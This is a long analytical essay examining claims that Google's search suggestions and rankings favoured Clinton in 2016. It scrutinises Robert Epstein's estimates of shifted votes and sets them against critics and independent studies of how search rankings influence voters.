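In June 2016, the argument moved from search results to search suggestions, the phrases Google offers to complete a query. SourceFed, a pop culture channel on YouTube, accused Google in a video on 9 June of hiding damaging suggestions about Hillary Clinton. For "Hillary Clinton cri", Google offered "crime reform" and "crisis", whereas Bing and Yahoo offered "criminal charges". Citing a research paper, SourceFed claimed that such manipulation could substantially influence elections, according to the fact-checking site Snopes. Facebook users viewed the video more than 14 million times within a day, according to Business Insider's *Read the response a top Google employee wrote*. Donald Trump, then the presumptive Republican nominee, said the alleged manipulation was "a disgrace" if true.

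Tamar Yehoshua, a Google vice president, said the system avoids completing any person's name with offensive or disparaging terms. Several tests supported her. CNNMoney (2016) reported that Rhea Drysdale, who ran a search optimisation company, had pointed out similar gaps for Trump in a Medium post. "Donald Trump la" brought up "laughing" but not "lawsuits", although far more people were searching for the lawsuits. *Did Google adjust its autocomplete algorithm to hide Hillary Clinton's problems?* (Graves, 2016), a fact check for PolitiFact, rated the accusation Mostly False. Graves tried "cri" after the names of Casey Anthony and George Zimmerman, whom juries had acquitted in murder cases, and got no suggestions. Search Engine Roundtable reproduced screenshots that Matt Cutts, a well-known Google engineer, had posted on Twitter, in which "hillary in", without the surname, brought up "hillary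 indictment" first.

These examples make it very unlikely that the filter was designed only to protect Clinton, but they don't show that it worked equally well for everyone. Graves found that "Donald Trump rac" still produced arguably offensive suggestions, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that "Donald Trump ra" brought up "racist". None of these testers compared a fixed list of insults across all the candidates.

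A few days before the video, the journalist Danny Sullivan reported on Google's search suggestions in Search Engine Land's *Google says it's not deliberately filtering "Crooked Hillary" suggested search*. Google suggested "Lying Ted", Trump's nickname for his rival Ted Cruz, but not "Crooked Hillary", although people searched for the two about equally often. It didn't suggest "Chicken Trump" either. Sullivan criticised Google for refusing to explain what it filtered, but he cared more about the search results and saw no sign that Google had slanted those towards Clinton.

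Epstein revived the accusation on 12 September in an article for Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. He chose Sputnik because it agreed not to edit his text, according to Lieberman's *Google Is Burying Negative Search Suggestions For Hillary Clinton*. His team had compared Google's suggestions with those of Bing and Yahoo, hiding its identity so that Google could not personalise the suggestions. For "hillary clinton is", Google offered "winning" and "awesome", while the other two offered phrases such as "a liar" and "a criminal". Since Google readily showed negative suggestions for other prominent people, including Trump, Epstein concluded that it suppressed negative suggestions selectively.

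Media Matters' *Trump's Debunked Google-Clinton Conspiracy Theory Comes Straight From Conservative And Russian Media* quotes Epstein as finding it "reasonable to conjecture" that Google employees removed the negative suggestions by hand. In 2015, he had mainly argued that Google could intervene in an election, but he was now suggesting that its staff were doing so. He admitted that nobody could prove it "without whistleblowers or warrants". The Daily Signal describes him as a Democrat who supported Clinton, so political preference doesn't explain the accusation.

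Mike King, a search marketing specialist, responded two days later in *Dr. Epstein, You Don't Understand How Search Engines Work* (2016). King's best point is that Bing and Yahoo are a poor baseline for judging Google's suggestions. Suggestions depend on what each search engine's users type, and Bing's users are older than Google's. Yahoo also ran on Bing's technology, so the similarity between their suggestions adds little evidence. King also thought Epstein had neglected location. Searches for "hillary clinton is a liar" came from only four states, while people nationwide searched for "hillary clinton dead", which Google did suggest.

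But King also rejected Google's explanation. He found some negative suggestions about Clinton and argued that the number of searches alone determines which suggestions appear. Sullivan's data contradict this, because "crooked hillary" had been more popular than "crooked smile" for over a month, yet Google suggested only "crooked smile". The two specialists agreed that Google wasn't trying to help Clinton, but the company had published too little for them to establish how its suggestions worked.

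Proof that the suggestions were slanted would not have confirmed the essay, because Epstein and Robertson had tested the order of results. Singhal's assurance that Google made no changes specific to elections also concerned only rankings. Google later adopted an election-specific rule for suggestions. In a letter to US senator Roger Marshall, Google (2024) said it bars election-related suggestions that people could interpret as taking a position.

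On 28 September 2016, Trump told a rally in Waukesha, Wisconsin, that Google's search engine "was suppressing the bad news about Hillary Clinton". 9to5Google thought he was probably referring to Epstein's Sputnik article, which Breitbart had picked up. Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, said that Google had been neutral and would remain so, according to Snopes' *Donald Trump Accuses Google of Bias in Search Engine Results* (2016). Trump had described missing search suggestions as suppressed news, but when Sullivan searched for the full phrase "crooked hillary" in June, the results were unflattering to Clinton.

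## From what Google could do to what Epstein says it did

In 2015, Epstein wrote about what Google could do to an election. In July 2019, he told a US Senate subcommittee that search results had shifted at least 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. He called this number "a rock-bottom minimum" in a range that ran up to 10.4 million. The Daily Signal quotes a passage in which he said he knew the number because of his "dozens of controlled experiments".

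The claim reached a much larger audience a month later, when Donald Trump tweeted that Google had manipulated between 2.6 and 16 million votes for Clinton. Clinton replied that the study was "debunked" and based on 21 undecided voters. Epstein corrected both in 18 tweets, which his institute, AIBRT, reproduced in *EPSTEIN TWEETSTORM August 20, 2019* (2019). His upper limit was 10.4 million votes, and he had never said that Google manipulated the election deliberately. Trump may have been thinking of another warning in the testimony, that the big technology companies together could shift more than 15 million votes in 2020.

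Epstein later dropped this caution. In December 2023, he told senators that Google had shifted the votes in 2016 "using subliminal techniques". He said its leaders had told employees after Trump's win that they would not let him win again, and that they "made good on this promise in 2020". He added that they stopped a Republican wave in 2022. The essay had treated a plot by executives as the least plausible of its three scenarios.

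### Where the 2.6 million comes from

Epstein supports the estimate with a monitoring project. In spring 2016, his institute recruited 95 people in 24 states, 21 of whom called themselves undecided. Over about six months, the project saved the first page of results from 13,207 election-related searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo, together with 98,044 web pages. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, rated the pages for bias, and Epstein combined the ratings with each page's position in the results. He told The Daily Signal that Google's results significantly favoured Clinton in all ten positions on the first page, and that he found no such bias on Bing or Yahoo.

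The project measured slant in search results, as the raters judged it, but not votes. It also did not measure how many undecided voters looked up the candidates on Google, or whether they saw results like the panel's. Epstein relied on his experiments to estimate the effect on those voters, and the search rankings in those experiments were probably far more lopsided than an ordinary results page.

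Epstein may not have used the slant in his calculation. According to the institute's own report, in February 2016, about three months before the recordings began, he started publishing articles that predicted a shift of at least 2.6 million votes. Yet he tweeted in 2019 that the level of bias he had found was enough to win Clinton between 2.6 and 10.4 million undecided voters. The lower figure may come from a worked example in the 2015 paper, in which rankings control a margin of 2 percent. About 129 million people voted for president in 2012, and 2 percent of that is 2.6 million. Kruzel (2019) asked Epstein for his formula and assumptions for a PolitiFact fact check, *Donald Trump wrong on Google manipulating election results*, but Epstein did not reply.

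If the number does come from that example, it is a change in the gap between the candidates, and half that many people would have switched. The institute seems to treat it as a change in the gap, because it suggests in its report that without the bias Clinton's popular-vote lead of 2,864,974 "might have been negligible". But if 2.6 million people had switched from Trump to Clinton, then without the bias Trump would have won the popular vote by about 2.3 million.

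Nicholas Diakopoulos, one of the researchers behind Slate's 2015 analysis, told Kruzel that the report contained too little information to judge whether the estimate was valid. Ryan Singel, a fellow at Stanford Law School, objected that the researchers had never defined bias and had simply asked strangers whether they saw any. That is a fair complaint, since an accurate report of a Trump scandal could count as pro-Clinton. But the 2015 experiments also used ratings by independent observers, and votes moved in the direction those ratings predicted, so such ratings can capture something that affects how people vote.

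The treatment of Gmail users is harder to defend. The researchers found less bias in the results of people with Gmail accounts and discarded those results, suggesting that Google might have identified these participants and sent them unbiased results. Singel called this "equally laughable and sad". Dropping people because their results look balanced makes the remaining results look more slanted, and it leaves out a very large group of Google's users. If results differed that much between two kinds of user, the makeup of the panel matters a great deal, which undermines one of Epstein's answers to the complaint about sample size, that more participants would have improved the finding "only marginally".

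Clinton's criticism about the 21 undecided voters is also misplaced, but for a different reason. Epstein could reasonably answer that his evidence for a slant was the thousands of saved searches, and that he wasn't using the 21 people to measure a change in votes. But no other part of the project measured a change in votes either.

### Slant, intent and Google's answers

Even a well-measured slant would not show that anyone at Google had created it. If all ten positions leaned towards Clinton, the cause might have been the pages available, because a search engine that favours established newspapers will pass on any slant in their coverage. The comparison with Bing and Yahoo helps to rule out a slant across the whole web, though those two shared the same technology. But the comparison can't show whether Google's results differed because of a political decision or because its search engine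 favoured different sources for other reasons.

In 2019, Epstein accepted this. He wrote in the tweets that AIBRT collected that it "doesn't matter" whether the bias was deliberate, because it would shift votes either way. That is true of the effect on voters and fits the essay's algorithm scenario, but intent does matter for the accusation he made in 2023.

As evidence of motive, Epstein has cited leaks, including emails in which Google employees discussed changing search functions to direct people to sites opposing Trump's travel ban. The emails suggest that some employees were willing to use search politically. But the travel ban came after the 2016 election, as did the staff meeting he described to the Senate, so neither the emails nor the meeting can show what Google had done before the election.

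A Google spokeswoman told The Daily Signal that the claim was inaccurate and had "been debunked since it was made in 2016". Her email linked to a 2016 report in Sputnik, and the reporter could not tell what the company meant by it. Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, gave a more substantial answer in an article for Fox News, writing that the algorithms "don't detect political perspectives", let alone rank pages by them. Like Singhal's denial in 2015, this does not rule out an accidental slant, which an algorithm that ignores politics could not detect.

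Epstein replied to his critics that no credible authority had debunked the project. When the Washington Post pointed out that the study had not been peer reviewed, he said that two scientific conferences had reviewed his method, and that peer review was "somewhat irrelevant" because he had built a monitoring system, not run an experiment. This defence might work for the saved search results, but not for an estimate of how many votes they changed, which is a scientific claim.

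### Larger panels and a larger forecast

Epstein has since built much bigger panels. In 2022, his team saved more than 2.5 million "ephemeral experiences" from the computers of 2,742 voters in ten swing states. These are search results, suggestions and other content that disappears after use. By December 2023, Epstein reported that the panel had more than 13,000 voters in all 50 states and had saved 66 million items, using a system that had cost $3 million. By March 2025, the panel had passed 16,000 voters and 120 million items, according to *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*.

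Records on this scale could do much to settle whether Google's results favoured a candidate in those elections. But in the same 2025 paper, Epstein and his co-authors write that they cannot yet measure exactly how much content with a consistent political slant voters see. Any estimate of how many votes were shifted depends on that measurement, so it is hard to see how Epstein could have known the number for 2016, when he had only 95 participants.

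His most interesting evidence of deliberate control is an episode he described in 2023. He had shared data with Senators Lee, Johnson and Cruz, who wrote to Google's chief executive. By Epstein's account, Google turned off the political bias in its search results that day and stopped showing partisan reminders to vote on its home page. An accidental slant would be unlikely to vanish on the day a letter arrived. Day-by-day records of the change, checked by someone outside the institute, would therefore be more useful than any of his vote estimates. In his testimony, Epstein instead supports the story with a 15-minute video from a 2021 conference.

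He also told the Senate that Google alone could move between 6.4 million and 25.5 million votes in the 2024 presidential election if nobody monitored it. Epstein repeated the range in testimony for a Texas hearing in 2024, adding "I do not exaggerate". His opening statement to the Senate gave no calculation for it. In both this range and the one for 2016, the upper figure is about four times the lower, so the figures look more like the result of a fixed multiplier than of separate measurements.

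The upper figure is implausible for search rankings alone. Even if it means a change in the gap between the candidates, and even with the 37.1 percent VMP from the 2015 online experiment, about 69 million undecided voters would have to look up the candidates and see heavily slanted results. About 158 million people voted in 2020. Epstein also counts other techniques, such as search suggestions and answer boxes, but the figure would then depend on his estimates of their effects.

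The forecast is also hard to test because Epstein expected the companies to back down if he completed his monitoring system. He could therefore read balanced results as a sign that monitoring worked and slanted results as proof of the threat.

### Epstein's later experiments

Epstein's institute has published experiments that make the effect look broader and larger. In their 2024 replication, Epstein and Li used the same mock search engine as in 2015 to test 1,137 US residents without strong opinions on one of three subjects: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. Slanted rankings increased the number of people choosing the favoured view by 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 percent respectively. For artificial intelligence, the number rose from 124 to 155 of the 246 people in the bias groups, a gain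 of 12.6 percentage points.

People who saw balanced results about fracking also turned against it, by 0.73 points on an 11-point scale. Compared with them, people who saw the pro-fracking order moved about 1.4 points in favor of fracking, and people who saw the anti-fracking order moved about 1.0 point against it. The experiments make it more believable that rankings can influence undecided people on many subjects. But they add little evidence about presidential campaigns, in which voters already know a good deal about the candidates.

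*The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* reports an experiment in which the candidates were Clinton and Trump. On 9 and 10 May 2016, the researchers recruited Americans who said they had not decided how to vote in the presidential election, and analysed data from 528 of them. Participants rated their familiarity with each candidate at about 8 out of 10. After one search, VMP was 11.5 percent, less than a third of the figure for the Australian candidates in the 2015 online experiment. Another group searched three times and saw results with the same slant but some new pages each time. Its VMP was 14.3 percent after the first search, 20.2 percent after the second and 22.6 percent after the third.

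These are the most relevant numbers for the 2016 claim, and the institute had collected them three years before Epstein's 2019 testimony. By a rough calculation, biased rankings would have had to reach about 23 million undecided voters who searched once, or 11.5 million who searched three times, to change the gap between the candidates by 2.6 million votes. Those groups equal roughly 17 and 8 percent of everyone who voted in 2016. The lower share isn't absurd, but all of those voters would have needed to see results as lopsided as the experiment's, and the monitoring project did not establish that anyone did.

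The paper describes the effect of repeated searches as additive, though the second search added 5.9 points to VMP and the third only 2.4. Repetition also doesn't resolve the 2015 paper's concern that the effect might fade. Participants did all three searches in one sitting and answered the voting questions right after each, whereas a real voter might search in September and vote in November. The researchers acknowledge that their findings give "no insights" into how long the changes last. Epstein and his co-authors mention Zweig's critique but respond only that it had not been peer reviewed, and they continue to use VMP.

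The larger numbers in the 2025 papers come from experiments with other kinds of influence and with candidates the participants barely knew, Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, who competed in Australia's 2019 election. With repeated exposure, VMP reached 69.1 percent on a simulated Twitter feed and 98.6 percent on a simulated voice assistant. In *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, 365 people in the bias groups used a mock search engine, Twitter feed and voice assistant in random order. VMP rose from 42.4 percent after one platform to 56.5 percent after two and 66.7 percent after all three.

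That increase does not show what Google could do by ordering its results. The Twitter feed carried an official-looking alert that the opponent had been caught spending taxpayers' money on a luxury holiday in Mexico, and the researchers swapped the names to suit the group. The voice assistant gave an answer supporting one candidate. Several companies could produce the combined effect in a real election only if they all favored the same candidate and voters believed what they read and heard despite everything else they knew.

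A written answer can recommend a candidate outright, so its influence is a separate question from that of a ranking. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested such answers in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*. Boxes above the search results, with text such as "Julia Gillard is the better candidate", shifted voting preferences by up to 38.6 percent, and several biased replies from a voice assistant shifted them by more than 65 percent. Search engines now write such answers with AI, and *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes what its researchers believe is the first experiment on the effect of these summaries. Among studies of newer systems, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) cites five papers from Epstein's group, and *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), on search pages and AI-generated podcasts, cites his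 experiments on search suggestions and on suppressing SEME.

### Tests by other researchers

In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein and his co-authors write that researchers have fully or partly replicated the search engine manipulation effect many times, and they cite 13 works. Six are by Epstein and various colleagues. One of the other seven is an experiment that found no effect of ranking order.

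Draws, Tintarev and colleagues reported that experiment in *This Is Not What We Ordered* (2021). They cited work by several groups on elections, medical treatments and vaccinations as evidence that biased rankings can change opinions, and they wanted to know why. People might give more weight to results higher in the list, or they might adopt the view that most of the pages they read support, regardless of order. Earlier experiments could not separate these explanations because the view that dominated the top of the list also dominated the first page.

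Draws and colleagues studied people with mild opinions on one of five subjects, such as whether zoos should exist. Each person saw a first page of ten results, five for and five against, ranked with one of three degrees of bias. The researchers had published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Most participants changed their attitudes after searching, but the degree of ranking bias made no difference. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the results they examined.

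This result narrows the essay's claim without refuting it. Google decides which results appear on the first page and in what order, and few people look further. A company could still influence voters by filling that page with one side's material, which is what Epstein and Robertson did in their experiments. But the result counts against Epstein's theory that daily use trains people to trust a page more because it ranks higher. It also suggests that his equal-time remedy could be simpler than he thought, since a balanced first page might be enough even if one candidate's pages come first.

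*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) reports another independent test, which gives conditional support for the effect. Researchers asked people for their opinion on a subject, showed them up to ten results in either the most or the least biased order, and asked again. A measure of the list's bias helped to predict how far opinions moved, but only when people clicked through to the articles. Rankings may therefore have less effect on people who only glance at the results, and the experiments by Epstein's group may overstate the effect because they asked participants to research the candidates.

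### What real results look like

Independent researchers have mostly found that Google's actual results don't favour a party. Over six months, Stanford scholars collected the first page of results for every candidate for federal office in the 2018 US election, about 4 million links. Stanford News reported that they found no favouritism for or against either major party. Bhatia cited a year-long assessment by The Economist that found no ideological bias in Google News.

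On the other side, Epstein and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found a significant liberal slant in Google's news boxes, though they concede that the cause might simply be a larger supply of left-leaning stories. Taken together, the evidence makes a permanent, company-wide policy of helping Democrats less likely, but it doesn't rule out a slant in 2016, because the Stanford data come too late to cover that year.

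Epstein objects to audits that don't use real people's computers, because Google personalises its results. Robertson, his co-author on the 2015 paper, later met that objection in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022). Volunteers installed a browser extension that saved the results Google showed them. The researchers collected about 105,000 results pages from 276 people in 2018 and 228,000 from 459 people in 2020. They scored each news site from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans).

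| Average difference between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News sites in their Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results they followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups fairly similar news, and the 2020 difference was about as large as the gap between The Washington Post and The New York Times. Differences in search terms, age and other characteristics largely explained the remaining difference. This weakens the idea that Google steers voters by sending partisans different news. The findings can't rule out a slant that everyone sees, because Robertson and colleagues compared groups of users and scored whole news sites instead of judging whether each page helped a candidate. Epstein reported this kind of slant for 2016.

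Robertson and colleagues conclude that users' own choices, more than Google's algorithm, drive how much partisan news they read. Position still influences those choices. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) found that a result's rank mattered more than whether people knew the news source. It also found that Google brought news sites a more politically mixed audience than they had without it. A high position can lead people to sources they would not have looked for, which supports the essay's basic premise. The partisans in Robertson's data often picked sources that suited their politics anyway, but strong partisans are also the people least likely to be undecided.
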